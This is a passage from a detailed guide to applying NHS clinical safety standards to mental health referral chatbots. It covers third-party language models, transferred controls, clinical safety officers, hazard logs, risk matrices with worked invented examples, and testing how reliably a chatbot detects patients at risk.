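Clause 2.5 of DCB0129 requires the supplier to assess the third-party products in its chatbot, which could include a database, a translation tool or a language model. BSMHFT warned in its 2020 policy that the makers of such products are unlikely to have assessed them for use in healthcare, and that updates can create new risks. The trust was writing about ordinary software, but its warnings apply well to general-purpose language models.

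A company that rents a model usually sends each patient's message to the developer's computers and receives a reply. It cannot normally inspect the training data, and it has no reliable way of tracing a harmful reply to a particular fault. A component like a PHQ-9 calculator is different because an engineer can read the formula and confirm that it is right for every possible set of answers.

The supplier can read what the developer publishes about the model's limits and forbidden uses, and test the model on the kinds of messages that distressed people write. It can also ask the developer whether it may stay on a fixed version, for how long, and how much warning it will get before the developer withdraws that version. Test results apply only to the model version and instructions the supplier tested, so a safety case that names the developer but not the version gives little information about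 the model patients are using now.

A cautious supplier would assume that the model could give a harmful reply to almost any message, and would rely on controls outside it. For example, a separate check could screen each patient message before the model answers and, if it detects danger, replace the reply with a fixed crisis message. The supplier can test these parts more thoroughly because it built them. But if the check is also a language model, perhaps the same one with different instructions, both could misinterpret the same euphemism. The safety case should not count the model and the check as two independent protections without evidence that they fail on different messages.

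BSMHFT expects its staff to confirm that the supplier's safety documents cover third-party products, and to check who is responsible for controlling the risks of updates. It also wants suppliers to keep the safety case report current and to tell the trust when the level of risk changes. A chatbot company can promise this only if the model's developer notifies it of changes. A service could reasonably ask to see the part of the contract between the two companies that covers this.

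Clause 2.5 already makes the supplier responsible whoever built the model, so that duty needs no new rule. But the clause does not specify how much evidence is enough when the supplier cannot look inside the component. NHS England has asked whether the standards should extend to integration with third-party systems, and whether their guidance should cover AI. Until it publishes a revision, the supplier and its clinical safety officer decide for themselves how much evidence is enough. In some cases the right decision will be to leave out the generative model and use scripted questions for the parts of the conversation where missing a patient at risk would be most dangerous.

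### Controls that the supplier leaves to the service

Clause 6.3.1 of DCB0129 lets a supplier rely on controls that another organisation will implement, such as human review. The supplier can build a flag, but it doesn't employ the clinician who reads it. If its safety case depends on a clinician reviewing every flagged referral on the same day, the NHS service has to provide that clinician.

The supplier must tell the deploying organisation about the risk controls it passes on, which official guidance calls transferred risk control measures. The AI and Digital Regulations Service says the deploying organisation must assess and implement them under DCB0160. NICE's view that the referral chatbots are low risk depends on such a control, because its committee relied on a clinician still making the assessment.

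The supplier may have rated the residual clinical risk as if the control were already working. If a chatbot flags a suicidal patient at 11pm on a Friday, and the service's duty clinician works from 9am to 5pm on weekdays, the flag waits 58 hours. The supplier's report may be sound for a service with weekend cover, but its rating doesn't hold in this one, so the service cannot sensibly copy that rating into its own hazard log. The service could pay for weekend cover, ask the supplier to change what the patient sees out of hours, or record a higher residual clinical risk and ask top management whether to accept it.

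Suppliers and deploying organisations both have reasons to be careless about transferred controls. A supplier can add "the service should have appropriate safeguarding procedures" to a document with almost no effort, and doing so may lower a risk rating. A control that vague is impossible to verify, because almost any service could say it complies, but the deploying organisation may not want to query it two weeks before launch. The organisation should ask the supplier to specify, for each transferred control, who acts, on what information and by when, and should then assign the control to a named person. It can also refuse a control. A service with no overnight staff can tell the supplier that it will not review flags overnight, and the supplier then has to find another control or exclude that use.

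NHS England asked in its consultation whether the standards should say more about organisations' accountability for risks that can transfer across systems, which suggests that it does not regard the current division of accountability as settled.

### Buying the chatbot, and where DTAC fits

Clause 2.5.1 of DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to ensure that both the supplier and the product comply with DCB0129. A company with a good safety process still needs a safety case for the particular chatbot it is selling. The AI and Digital Regulations Service's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* states that organisations should not adopt technology that does not meet the standards.

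The Birmingham and Solihull policy is more permissive. It allows an executive to authorise a product that does not comply with DCB0129 if the trust's own assessment finds that the benefits outweigh the risk. The trust accepts that it might then have to write the missing safety material itself. This permission is difficult to reconcile with clause 2.5.1. It would also be a poor option for a chatbot, because the trust would have to reconstruct a safety argument without access to the design records, the training data or the supplier's failed tests.

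Buyers usually check compliance through DTAC, which covers clinical safety, data protection, technical security, interoperability, and usability and accessibility. The supplier fills in the form and attaches its evidence, including its DCB0129 documents where that standard applies, and the buyer assesses them. Suppliers must keep a current form for each version of the product, according to NHS England's *How Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC) works*. A chatbot that changes every few weeks could therefore need many forms, but the service can first check whether the form matches the version on its website.

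The latest DTAC form dates from 24 February 2026 and has 25% fewer questions than its predecessor. NHS England's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria (DTAC)* told buyers and suppliers to stop using the old form from 6 April. techUK's *Event roundup DTAC reform* calls the new form "Version 2" and reports that purchases already under way did not have to start again. If a service holds an older form for a chatbot it was buying that spring, that is therefore not necessarily a mistake.

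Each buyer makes its own DTAC assessment. No national body grants approval, although people often speak of a product "having DTAC" and NICE made DTAC approval a condition of using both referral chatbots. NHS England is exploring a certification scheme but does not endorse any of the private ones. A service that sees "DTAC certified" in a brochure should find out who certified the product and what evidence they looked at. For the clinical safety part of the assessment, NHS England suggests making someone like the chief clinical information officer or an executive nurse accountable, with a clinical safety officer or safety engineer as the expert.

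Some of DTAC's rules on scope are particularly relevant to chatbots:

- It applies to trials and to products that arrive outside normal purchasing. This is useful because clause 2.5.1 refers to procurement, and a supplier offering a free pilot might argue that there hasn't been one.
- It does not apply to general-purpose software that happens to be used in healthcare, such as an HR system. A general-purpose language model might fit that description, but a chatbot that someone has set up to take therapy referrals does not.
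- An NHS trust that builds its own chatbot has to meet the same requirements, though it can check them during development. If it then offers the chatbot to another trust, even for free, it becomes the manufacturer and has to supply the documents.

Buyers are not supposed to write their own versions of the DTAC form, but they can send extra questions that don't duplicate it. Good questions would be how often the chatbot misses patients at risk and which language model, if any, it uses. Services should also check more than the form, because NHS England notes that products for Talking Therapies may have to meet requirements that DTAC doesn't cover.

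NHS England has removed clinical safety questions that overlap with device law, and wants to remove more for products in Class IIa and above, so that suppliers do not have to prove the same thing twice. This is sensible for many devices. For a chatbot like Limbic Access, it would be less so if buyers came to rely on the device certificate instead, because the certificate is not evidence of how well the product detects patients at risk.

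### Why one supplier case serves many sites but each site needs its own

A product needs only one DCB0129 safety case, which the supplier can reuse for every customer. But every organisation deploying the product needs its own DCB0160 assessment, as Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, a study of NHS organisations. Passing DTAC does not remove this requirement, because DTAC tests whether a product is suitable for the NHS in general.

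Clause 4.2.3 requires the deploying organisation to define its own users and setting. The same software fault can carry a different clinical risk in different services. For example, two services might use identical software, but in one a clinician reads every referral before anyone books an appointment, while in the other an administrator checks the referrals and passes on anything alarming. Suppose a patient writes "I've sorted everything out for the kids" and the chatbot doesn't flag it. The first service has a second chance to notice the sentence, because it might worry the clinician. The second service probably does not, because the sentence might mean nothing in particular to the administrator.

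Users also differ between services. One service might accept referrals from 16-year-olds or serve many people who speak English as an additional language. Another might have closed its other online route, so people who dislike chatbots have to phone. The supplier can anticipate some of these differences, but it cannot know the mix of patients in each area.

Clause 7.1.1 adds a duty to assess local customisation. This duty is substantial for Wysa's assistant because each service sets the criteria that the report uses. A service that loosens a criterion to reduce false alarms changes how the product handles patients at risk, and the supplier's evidence may no longer describe how it behaves there. Smaller settings also matter. If someone copies the crisis page from a neighbouring service and forgets to change the telephone number, the software will work as designed but send suicidal patients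 to a team that can't help them.

Organisations can share some of the work. NHS England lets a lead organisation assess a product against DTAC for several others, provided that each organisation using the product keeps its own responsibility. In general practice, there were national risk assessments for online triage systems during the Covid-19 pandemic, but NHS England still expected each practice to carry out the DCB0160 activities itself.

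Many Talking Therapies services use Limbic Access, and it would be wasteful for each of them to identify the same hazards from scratch, such as patients misspelling words. NHS England has asked how organisations that use the same technology could apply the standards more effectively together. A shared list of hazards would save time and would probably be better than what most services could write alone. However, a busy service might change only the name on the document and copy the rest, including another service's opening hours. Sharing makes sense for hazards that come from the software, as long as each service uses the time it saves to examine its own staffing, patients and settings.

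### The clinical safety officer

The clinical safety officers of both the supplier and the NHS organisation must be registered clinicians with training in risk management. *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025), by the clinical safety consultancy Safehand, notes that the standards do not say whether the registration must be in the UK. NHS England has indicated in the past that overseas registration is acceptable. Safehand doubts that someone who has no knowledge of the NHS and cannot practise in the UK can realistically preside over a UK safety assessment. This objection seems stronger for the NHS organisation's officer, who has to judge whether a local service will respond in time, than for a supplier's officer who is mainly judging software.

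The training requirement has become less specific. BSMHFT's 2020 policy described a one-day NHS Digital workshop as a statutory requirement for the officer. The old DTAC form also required the supplier's officer to have taken NHS Digital's training, but the new form does not. NHS England asked in its consultation what the minimum qualifications should be, and whether experienced people without a clinical registration should be able to do the job. The standards do not restrict the role to a particular clinical specialty, so a career surgeon could approve the safety case for a chatbot that talks to suicidal people. An organisation in that position should make sure that mental health clinicians take part in the hazard workshops.

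The clinical safety officer makes sure the organisation follows its risk management process, and approves the plan, the hazard log and the safety case report. To do this, the supplier's officer judges evidence about design, testing and third-party products, and the service's officer judges whether local arrangements support the supplier's assumptions. In Birmingham and Solihull, the officer also checks that the evidence in the risk management file supports the safety case report, recommends whether the system is safe to deploy, and tells the executive lead about any unacceptable risk.

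Top management, not the clinical safety officer, makes the final decision. Clause 2.2.2 of DCB0160 requires top management to authorise the deployment and accept the residual clinical risk on the organisation's behalf. At BSMHFT, the director of nursing does this. Safehand's *The Clinical Safety Officer* states that the officer is not personally accountable for clinical safety, "contrary to what is often said". The confusion is understandable because NHS England's own consultation describes officers as giving "clinical sign-off" that a technology can be used safely, which sounds like final approval.

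Neither standard explicitly gives the officer the power to stop a launch. The officer has some leverage, because an organisation that launches without an approved safety case report has not followed the standard. But top management could press the officer to approve it, or appoint someone more agreeable. The standards also do not require the officer to be independent of the employer. At a small chatbot company, the officer could be a founder with shares whose value depends on the launch.

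A clinical safety officer who works with the developers every day can object to a feature while it is still a sketch, whereas an outsider may see only the finished documents. A founder who is also a clinician may understand the product better than anyone else. But nobody outside the company has to agree with an in-house officer's judgement of a Class I product until a buyer reads the report, and the buyer's own officer also works for an organisation that may badly want the chatbot. 8fold Governance, another consultancy, argues that the burden too often falls on officers without visible support from senior leaders, and wants a named executive to take charge. Even without a change to the standards, a trust could have its officer put the recommendation in writing and require the executive to record the reasons for overruling it.

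### Part-time and contracted officers

The standards require a clinical safety officer but set no minimum hours, and they allow the officer to work part-time or under contract. This is often the only practical arrangement. A start-up with ten staff may not have enough safety work for a full-time clinician, and a small provider may not employ anyone with the right training. NHS England advises GP practices without this expertise to approach their commissioner or primary care network (a local group of practices), but says the practice remains responsible for running its digital tools safely.

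Consultancies also provide clinical safety officers. 8fold Governance's *Expert insights clinical safety in demand by regulators providers* describes monthly sessions in which the company's officers compare lessons from recent work. A clinician who is a trust's only safety officer may have nobody to compare lessons with. A contracted officer may also have seen the same fault in other products, and can probably give unwelcome advice more easily than an employee whose manager is sponsoring the project.

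There is little published evidence on how well contracted officers perform, so the drawbacks described here are partly common sense. An officer who visits for a few days may approve a document that promises same-day review without learning that the duty clinician is on long-term leave. An officer paid per report also has an incentive to finish the report. The most serious problem is probably continuity. NHS England describes DCB0129 as requiring an officer throughout the development lifecycle, and a chatbot's development continues after launch. If the contract ends on launch day, nobody with the right standing is available to judge the next change to the language model. NHS England withholds compliance with the clinical safety standard from GP system suppliers until they have an officer in post.

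Part-time officers who are already employees have clinical work that competes with the safety work and usually feels more urgent. The consultation lists protected time among the kinds of support that officers might need. A deploying organisation can act before the consultation concludes. It can set aside hours in the officer's job plan, or write into a contractor's agreement that the officer will stay on after launch, visit the team that reviews flags, and have direct access to the executive who authorises the deployment. It should also ask whether the contractor's firm wrote the supplier's safety case. The standards don't appear to forbid a consultancy from working for both sides, but the service would then be paying the firm to review its own work.

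## Writing the hazard log

A hazard log is usually a spreadsheet with one row for each way the software could harm a patient. The evidence in the safety case report comes from the log, so a careless log weakens the report. BSMHFT tells its staff to update the log for as long as the software is in use, and to issue a fixed version with every safety case report. The fixed version shows what the team knew when top management accepted the risk.

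### The hazard workshop

The mental health trust for Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys (TEWV) lists who should attend a hazard workshop in its *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023). The clinical safety officer runs the workshop, and the supplier demonstrates the product and answers questions. The project team, IT and information governance staff, a clinician, and patients or carers then suggest what could go wrong and what already guards against it. A service introducing a referral chatbot should also invite the administrator who opens new referrals and the clinician who would phone flagged patients. eHealth Ireland's *Digital health clinical safety overview* recommends a similar mix of people and suggests asking each of them to make their own list of what could go wrong.

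TEWV uses the Structured What-If Technique (SWIFT). The team divides the new process into small tasks and tests each one against a set of guidewords, which participants receive in advance. With a referral chatbot, one task might be opening the report. The guideword "late" would lead to the question "What if nobody opens it until Monday?", and "missing" to "What if the flag isn't there?" The UK's Ministry of Defence advises recording the consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations next to each question. It considers SWIFT most suitable for relatively simple failures, and says people mostly use it alongside more structured techniques.

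Clinicians and engineers tend to notice different hazards. In *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT*, Habli, White and colleagues held workshops in 2016 with 34 people, mostly clinicians and engineers, and then reviewed 20 safety cases. The engineers were more comfortable imagining failures that had not happened, while the clinicians relied on problems they had already met. Clinicians also treated some of the engineers' hazards, such as a delay in providing care, as ordinary quality problems from which patients recover. Delay is the main way a referral chatbot could contribute to a death, although patients may well recover from a late referral for mild insomnia. The person running the workshop therefore has to ask which patients would be waiting.

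Teams also confuse hazards with their causes. White (2019), in *A Structured Methodology for Systematically Describing Health Informatics Hazards*, warned that health organisations tend to record software bugs without linking them to patient harm. White's survey of NHS commissioning groups received only seven usable responses. All seven respondents chose the correct definition of a hazard, but none of the five who then sorted a short scenario into causes, hazards, controls and accidents got all of it right. This is very little evidence. Habli and colleagues found the same confusion, but White worked on both studies. The distinction is still useful. "The software does not recognise misspellings" is a cause. The hazard is that a patient who discloses suicidal intent joins the routine queue, and the harm is that they die or injure themselves before anyone calls.

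### What each column holds

The columns in BSMHFT's template follow the order of the work. The first few record the hazard's number, name, description, possible effect on the patient and possible causes. The next columns record the existing controls and the initial rating, which consists of severity, likelihood and their combined score. Four columns then list additional controls, one each for design, testing, training and changes to how the service works. After the residual rating, the last columns list the remaining actions, their owners and the status of the hazard.

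Counting testing as a control is a little odd, because a test can show that a safeguard works but does not itself protect anyone. The template also has no column for evidence, although BSMHFT expects the log to refer to it, so a service would benefit from adding one.

A hazard's status can be open, transferred or closed. "Transferred" means that the supplier has finished its actions but the deploying organisation has not. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, written for a national standard on referrals, transferred some residual risks to the organisations that would implement the standard, with guidance on what to do. A service that receives a transferred hazard should keep it open in its own log until the service has completed its own actions. "Closed" means only that everyone has completed their actions, so a closed hazard can still harm someone.

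NHS England expects a supplier's log to show the whole history of each hazard, with version control or timestamps. This expectation is set out in its *Clinical Safety* requirements, which have applied since July 2026 to products in its catalogue for GP practices and some other services. Its clinical safety group reviews these logs before release. A Talking Therapies service could ask a chatbot supplier for the same history, so that it can ask why, for example, a hazard's score fell from 4 to 2 the week before launch.

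### Severity, likelihood and the matrix

The official implementation guidance combines severity and likelihood in a five-by-five matrix. The safety case for the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers shared care records, includes the full matrix, and TEWV uses the same scores.

| Likelihood of harm | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high: certain or almost certain | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
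| High: very possible, and expected in most cases | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium: possible | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low: could occur, but usually will not | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low: negligible or nearly so | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The severity category depends on how bad the harm is and whether it affects more than one patient. Most kinds of harm move up one category when they affect several patients.

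| Severity | Harm to one patient | Harm to several patients |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience | None listed |
| Significant | Minor injury with slower recovery, or significant psychological trauma | Minor injury with quick recovery, minor upset or inconvenience |
| Considerable | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma | Minor injury with slower recovery, or significant psychological trauma |
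| Major | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with slower recovery | Severe injury with quick recovery, or severe psychological trauma |
| Catastrophic | None listed | Death, permanent life-changing incapacity, or severe injury with slower recovery |

The score determines what the organisation has to do:

- 1 is acceptable, and needs no further action.
- 2 is tolerable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit.
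- 3 is undesirable. The organisation should try to reduce the risk, and can accept it only when further reduction is impractical.
- 4 and 5 are unacceptable, and the organisation must remove the hazard or reduce the risk.

Likelihood in this matrix means the likelihood that a patient comes to harm, not that the software fails. A chatbot might misread messages every day without hurting anyone, because most of the messages are about sleep or work, while a fault that occurs once a year might affect a patient in immediate danger. An engineer can estimate how often the software fails, but the team also needs a clinician to judge what happens to the patient next.

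Almost any software fault could kill someone in extraordinary circumstances, so TEWV tells its teams to rate the typical, realistic outcome. This advice stops teams from rating every hazard as Major. It should not lower the severity rating when a suicidal patient joins the routine queue, because death is a realistic outcome for someone who needs help the same day.

### A missed-risk entry for an invented service

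Suppose a Talking Therapies service receives 12,000 chatbot referrals a year, 360 of them (3%) from patients who need same-day contact. The hazard is that a patient discloses suicidal intent, the chatbot does not flag it, and the patient joins the routine queue. For simplicity, assume all 360 disclose their intent in some form. Patients who conceal it need a separate entry, because most of the controls below would not help them.

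The existing controls are the ones that any such service would have: a clinician assesses the patient eventually, and the patient can call 999, NHS 111 or their GP in the meantime. The team then needs two estimates. Suppose that the chatbot, as first supplied, misses one in five of these patients, and that one in 50 of the missed patients dies or is severely injured before anyone contacts them. These rates are invented, and a real service would have to justify its own. They give:

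360 × 1/5 × 1/50 = 1.44 deaths or severe injuries a year

The severity is Major, because each event affects one patient. The likelihood is harder, because the matrix does not specify what a "case" or an "occasion" is. The same estimate can produce three different scores:

| What the team measures | Likelihood of death or severe injury | Category | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each referral | About 1 in 8,300 | Very low | 2 |
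| Each missed patient | 1 in 50 | Low | 3 |
| Each year of operation | About 76% chance of at least one | High | 4 |

A team could defend any of these readings, yet one makes the hazard tolerable and another makes it unacceptable. The yearly figure seems the most sensible, because top management is accepting the risk for the whole service, not a single referral. Its drawback is that a large service gets a worse score than a small one with identical software. The organisation should record its chosen measure in the risk management plan before anyone calculates a score. MOD's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows likelihood bands to be expressed in words, as a rough frequency such as once a year at one site, or as numerical probabilities. Using frequencies or probabilities would remove most of this ambiguity.

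Based on the yearly figure, the initial rating is Major severity and High likelihood, which gives a score of 4. The service cannot launch without further controls. The next table matches a control to each cause.

| Cause | Additional control | Owner | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous wording, such as "I won't be a problem for much longer" | The chatbot asks every patient directly about suicidal thoughts and whether they can stay safe, and flags a worrying answer whatever else they typed | Supplier's product lead | Test results for the live version, and a count of patients who skip the question |
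| The patient leaves before the questionnaire ends | The chatbot asks for a phone number and asks the safety question first, then sends unfinished conversations to the service | Supplier's product lead | Test scripts that stop at every screen, and a monthly count of unfinished conversations received |
| The patient has limited English | The first screen offers a same-day call with an interpreter in the patient's own language | Service's access manager | Tests by fluent speakers, and records of the calls |
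| The flag never reaches the patient record | The software alerts the duty clinician if the record does not confirm a flag within 15 minutes | Service's systems manager | A test in which someone cuts the connection on purpose |
| Staff assume that the chatbot has already screened everyone | A clinician reads every referral on the day it arrives, and the report has no "low risk" label | Service's clinical lead | The rota, the written procedure, and an audit of when staff opened unflagged referrals |

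The last control requires staff to read about 33 referrals a day, including at weekends. If the service cannot staff these reviews, it must not count the control.

Suppose the other changes reduce the chatbot's misses from one in five to one in ten, and the clinician who reads the referrals notices three-quarters of the patients it still misses. Nine patients a year would then stay in the routine queue:

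360 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/50 = 0.18 deaths or severe injuries a year

This is about one every five and a half years, or a 16% chance in any given year. The severity is still Major, because the controls don't make a suicide attempt less dangerous. The likelihood falls to Low, and the residual score is 3.

The three-quarters figure needs particular care because the clinician reads the same text that the software processes. A service should test the figure by giving clinicians a sample of referrals that the chatbot missed and counting how many they notice.

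A score of 3 is probably right, because a 2 would require the likelihood of a death or severe injury to be negligible. If the service took that to mean a 1% chance in a year, it could leave only one patient in the wrong queue every two years. The log should therefore record the 3 and explain why further reduction is impractical. For example, the service might have considered phoning all 12,000 patients on the day they refer themselves and found that this would take clinicians away from treatment. Top management can then decide whether to accept that reason.

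One cause, a silent failure of the connection to the record, may need its own row. A single failure lasting a month would affect about 30 patients who needed same-day contact. More than one of them could die, which would make the severity Catastrophic, and every Catastrophic hazard scores at least 3.

### Four shorter entries

The same service would need many more rows than the four below, which assume that its chatbot writes some of its own replies between the set questions.

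| Hazard | Initial rating | Main controls and owners | Evidence required | Residual rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot flags patients who are not in danger, and the calls upset them | Significant, Very high: 4 | A clinician phones before involving anyone else, and the record shows "unconfirmed" until then (service's clinical lead) | Audit of calls, complaints, and feedback from patients | Significant, Medium: 2 |
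| The chatbot writes harmful advice, such as agreeing that a patient's family would be better off without them | Major, Medium: 3 | A fixed crisis message replaces the generated reply whenever a separate check detects danger (supplier's product lead) | Repeated tests on the live model version, including long conversations | Major, Low: 3 |
| The chatbot stops working at night, and a distressed patient gives up | Considerable, Medium: 3 | A separately hosted page appears with crisis numbers and a way to request a call (service's systems manager) | A planned shutdown to check that the page appears and the requests arrive | Considerable, Low: 2 |
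| A patient believes that a person is reading, discloses an overdose, and waits for a reply | Major, Medium: 3 | The chatbot explains that nobody is reading now, both at the start and after any sign of danger, and shows a button to call for help (supplier's product lead) | User tests in which patients explain who will read their messages and when | Major, Low: 3 |

False flags have an initial score of 4, the same as missed suicidal intent, because minor upset to several patients counts as Significant and some upset is almost certain. A manager who looked only at the scores might think the two hazards were equally urgent and raise the threshold for flagging, which would leave more patients at risk in the routine queue. TEWV requires its teams to check whether a new control creates a hazard or worsens an existing one, and any change to the threshold needs that check for both hazards.

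Two of the other rows keep a score of 3 even though their controls reduce the likelihood, because Medium and Low likelihood have the same score in the Major column. The service should still add the controls, and the log should show the change in likelihood so that nobody later removes the controls thinking they made no difference.

### How hazard logs go wrong

The column headings cause confusion. Safehand reports that "initial clinical risk" and "existing controls" come up on every one of the 25 or more courses it runs each year. The standards define initial clinical risk as the risk after "retained" controls, without defining "retained". The guidance describes existing controls as measures that are already in place and will remain so. Safehand points out that, under this definition, the residual rating used to decide whether to launch would depend on measures that are not yet in place.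 It adds that once the service introduces those measures, they become "existing" and reduce the initial rating instead of the residual one.

Safehand's convention is to count as existing controls only what the clinical setting normally provides, such as professional training and common practice. Everything the organisation adds is an additional control. TEWV does much the same, and the worked entry above follows this approach. If the invented service had treated the daily reading of referrals as an existing control, its initial estimate would have been 0.36 deaths or severe injuries a year, with a likelihood of Medium and a score of 3 instead of 4. A manager who later cut the weekend rota could then read the log without realising how much depended on the clinician reading the referrals.

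A deploying organisation can also inherit this problem from its supplier. Concentric Health's *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, for a product that handles patients' consent to treatment, rates the likelihood of harm with existing controls in place. It lists six moderate hazards, nine low ones and none higher. The template includes instructions for the customer to adapt the log and consider whether to add controls, but a busy customer could easily leave the ratings unchanged.

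Clause 5.1.2 makes the initial rating even more important, because the organisation does not have to consider further controls if the initial clinical risk is acceptable. This is reasonable for trivial hazards, since writing controls for every one leaves less time for the dangerous ones. But it also gives a team that wants to finish early a reason to choose a low initial rating.

Small differences in wording affect this rule too. The NHS version of the matrix describes a score of 2 as "tolerable" if further reduction costs more than it is worth, while TEWV's describes it as "acceptable" on the same condition. A hurried reader of TEWV's table could overlook the condition and apply clause 5.1.2. If the same reader had also measured likelihood per referral, the missed suicidal patients in the example would start with a score of 2, and the log could end up with no additional controls for them,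 even though each step looked defensible. An organisation can prevent this by writing in its plan that only a score of 1 ends the search for controls, or that any hazard with a realistic chance of death needs a full analysis whatever its score.

Many weak logs rely on training or a disclaimer. "Staff trained to review referrals" is not enough as the only control for missed suicidal intent, because new staff may start before their training and trained staff may forget it when they are busy. Training is useful when it supports something more definite, like a rule that a named clinician reads every referral by the end of the day. A notice that the chatbot is "not for emergencies" is weaker still. Someone who has felt suicidal for months may not think of it as an emergency, so the 360 patients in the example would probably have seen the notice and carried on.

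TEWV requires its teams, before launch, to trace controls to evidence such as test scripts, configuration decisions, training materials or operating procedures. It exempts controls that are simple statements of fact about the product's design or intended use. This avoids pointless paperwork for some controls, but a disclaimer could also qualify for the exemption. A supplier may truthfully state that its chatbot is not intended for people in crisis, but people in crisis can still use it.

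Training slides and signed procedures show only that a control exists, so they do not justify lowering a hazard from High to Low. TEWV also evaluates whether controls work, through testing and through monitoring after launch, so some of the evidence for a residual rating may not exist on launch day. Until it does, a cautious service would keep the higher likelihood rating or start with a small number of patients.

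Copying is another common problem. Habli and colleagues found that many health organisations adopted the supplier's log without adapting it enough to their own setting. One participant described hazards "often lifted from other documents" and work that a single clinician did at the last minute. Others blamed a lack of funding. A reader can often recognise a copied log by hazards, such as "wrong prescription", that could apply to any hospital. The equivalent in a chatbot's log would be "incorrect triage", with no mention of which patients, which queue or how long they would wait.

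### Whether the matrix suits generated replies

If a scripted chatbot fails to flag a particular misspelling, the team can estimate how often patients type it and how often harm follows. A generative chatbot may answer the same message safely 99 times and dangerously once, so the team also has to estimate how the reply varies, and repeat this whenever the model changes.

The case for keeping the matrix is that it rates harm to patients, however the software works. Health services already use it for hazards involving tired or distracted staff, whose behaviour varies at least as much as a chatbot's. A shared scale also lets top management compare a chatbot with the other systems it has to authorise. The 11 focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 wanted to keep and update the standards, and concluded that no other existing standard could replace them. They listed AI governance among the gaps,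 but NHS England's summary of their findings does not mention the matrix.

A single square on a risk matrix can make a guess look like a measurement. A team with no data on harmful replies still has to choose a likelihood, and "Low" looks the same in the log whether it came from 50,000 test conversations or an optimistic discussion. Teams also have to list hazards before they can rate them. In a what-if workshop, a team can easily identify a lost flag but may not anticipate a conversation in which the chatbot gradually agrees with a patient's hopelessness over 40 messages. *System Safety for Health Information Technology* (2025), a report on software that supports clinical decisions, concludes that people find most of the software's faults by chance, often during live care, and that user reports and a finite number of test cases cannot reliably find the critical ones. Chatbots that write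 their own replies have far more possible outputs to check than this software does.

A generative chatbot's failures may also share a cause. Unlike a distracted clinician's mistake with one patient, a bad model update could affect every conversation that night. The team would then have to decide whether the hazard is Major or Catastrophic, and the matrix has no rule for rating a rare fault that affects everyone when it happens.

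These objections apply more to how teams choose a likelihood than to the matrix itself. Teams can still use the matrix to record a decision about a generative chatbot if the log also gives the number of tests, the model version and the uncertainty in the result. If a supplier runs 300 independent test conversations and sees no harmful replies, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (the 95% confidence limit, calculated as three divided by the number of tests). Across 12,000 referrals a year, that would mean up to 120 harmful replies. To support a claim of fewer than one in 12,000, the supplier would need about 36,000 conversations without a harmful reply, and those conversations would have to resemble the ones that real patients have.

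Few small suppliers could have clinicians check that many conversations every time the model changes. Software could do some of the checking, but suppliers would then need evidence that it recognises harmful replies. An intake chatbot can avoid much of this testing by using scripted wording for the most dangerous subjects, but a support chatbot built for open conversation mostly cannot. If its supplier cannot show how often it gives harmful replies, the service should leave the likelihood at its initial rating and ask top management to decide on that basis.

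## Testing whether the chatbot recognises a patient at risk

The missed-risk entry in the hazard log relied on an estimate that the improved chatbot would miss one in ten of the patients who need same-day contact. Clause 6.3.3 requires organisations to verify that their controls work, so someone has to test that estimate. If a tester types "I want to kill myself" and a flag appears, this proves only that the flag exists. To show that it works, the supplier has to measure how often it appears for the patients who need it, using the words those patients use.

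The supplier also has to define "at risk" and "detected". "At risk" could mean anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, or only someone who needs a call that day. "Detected" could mean that the chatbot displayed a crisis number, or that a flag reached the patient's record. Some of the studies below count displaying a crisis number as a success, but an NHS service has still missed the patient if nobody is alerted.

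### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

Sensitivity is the proportion of patients at risk whom the chatbot flags. Specificity is the proportion of patients not at risk whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value is the proportion of flagged patients who are at risk.

Suppose the chatbot in the hazard log example, with 12,000 referrals a year and 360 patients at risk, has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%. Its results for the year would be:

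| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 342 | 18 | 360 |
| Not at risk | 1,164 | 10,476 | 11,640 |
| Total | 1,506 | 10,494 | 12,000 |

The chatbot misses 18 patients at risk. Only 342 of its 1,506 flags are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 23%. This is normal when few patients are at risk, because even a small error rate among the 11,640 people who are not at risk can produce more false flags than there are patients at risk.

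Positive predictive value therefore depends on the mix of patients as well as the software. Testers often use equal numbers of risky and ordinary messages. With 500 of each, the same chatbot would produce 475 correct flags and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 90%. A service that sees this figure in a brochure needs to recalculate it for the mix of patients in its own referrals.

A single accuracy figure is even less useful. The chatbot in the table classifies 90% of patients correctly, but a chatbot that never flagged anyone would classify 97% correctly.

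If the supplier lowered the threshold for a flag, and this raised sensitivity to 99% but reduced specificity to 80%, the chatbot would miss about four patients instead of 18, but false flags would double to 2,328. This would be an improvement only if staff could still review every flag promptly.

### How many true cases a test needs

As with harmful replies, a supplier needs about 300 true cases without a miss to claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 1%. A chatbot that missed 1% of patients at risk would have only a 5% chance of catching 300 in a row (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). With one miss, the supplier would need about 475 cases for the same claim. With 60 cases and no misses, it could claim only that the miss rate is under 5%, which could still mean up to 18 missed patients a year in the example service.

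Only patients at risk count towards the 300. A test on 50,000 messages about insomnia gives no information about sensitivity. At the example service's rate of 3%, a team would have to go through 10,000 ordinary referrals, or ten months' worth, to find 300 true cases. The cases also have to differ. Running 30 messages ten times each shows whether the software is consistent, but still tests it on only 30 cases.

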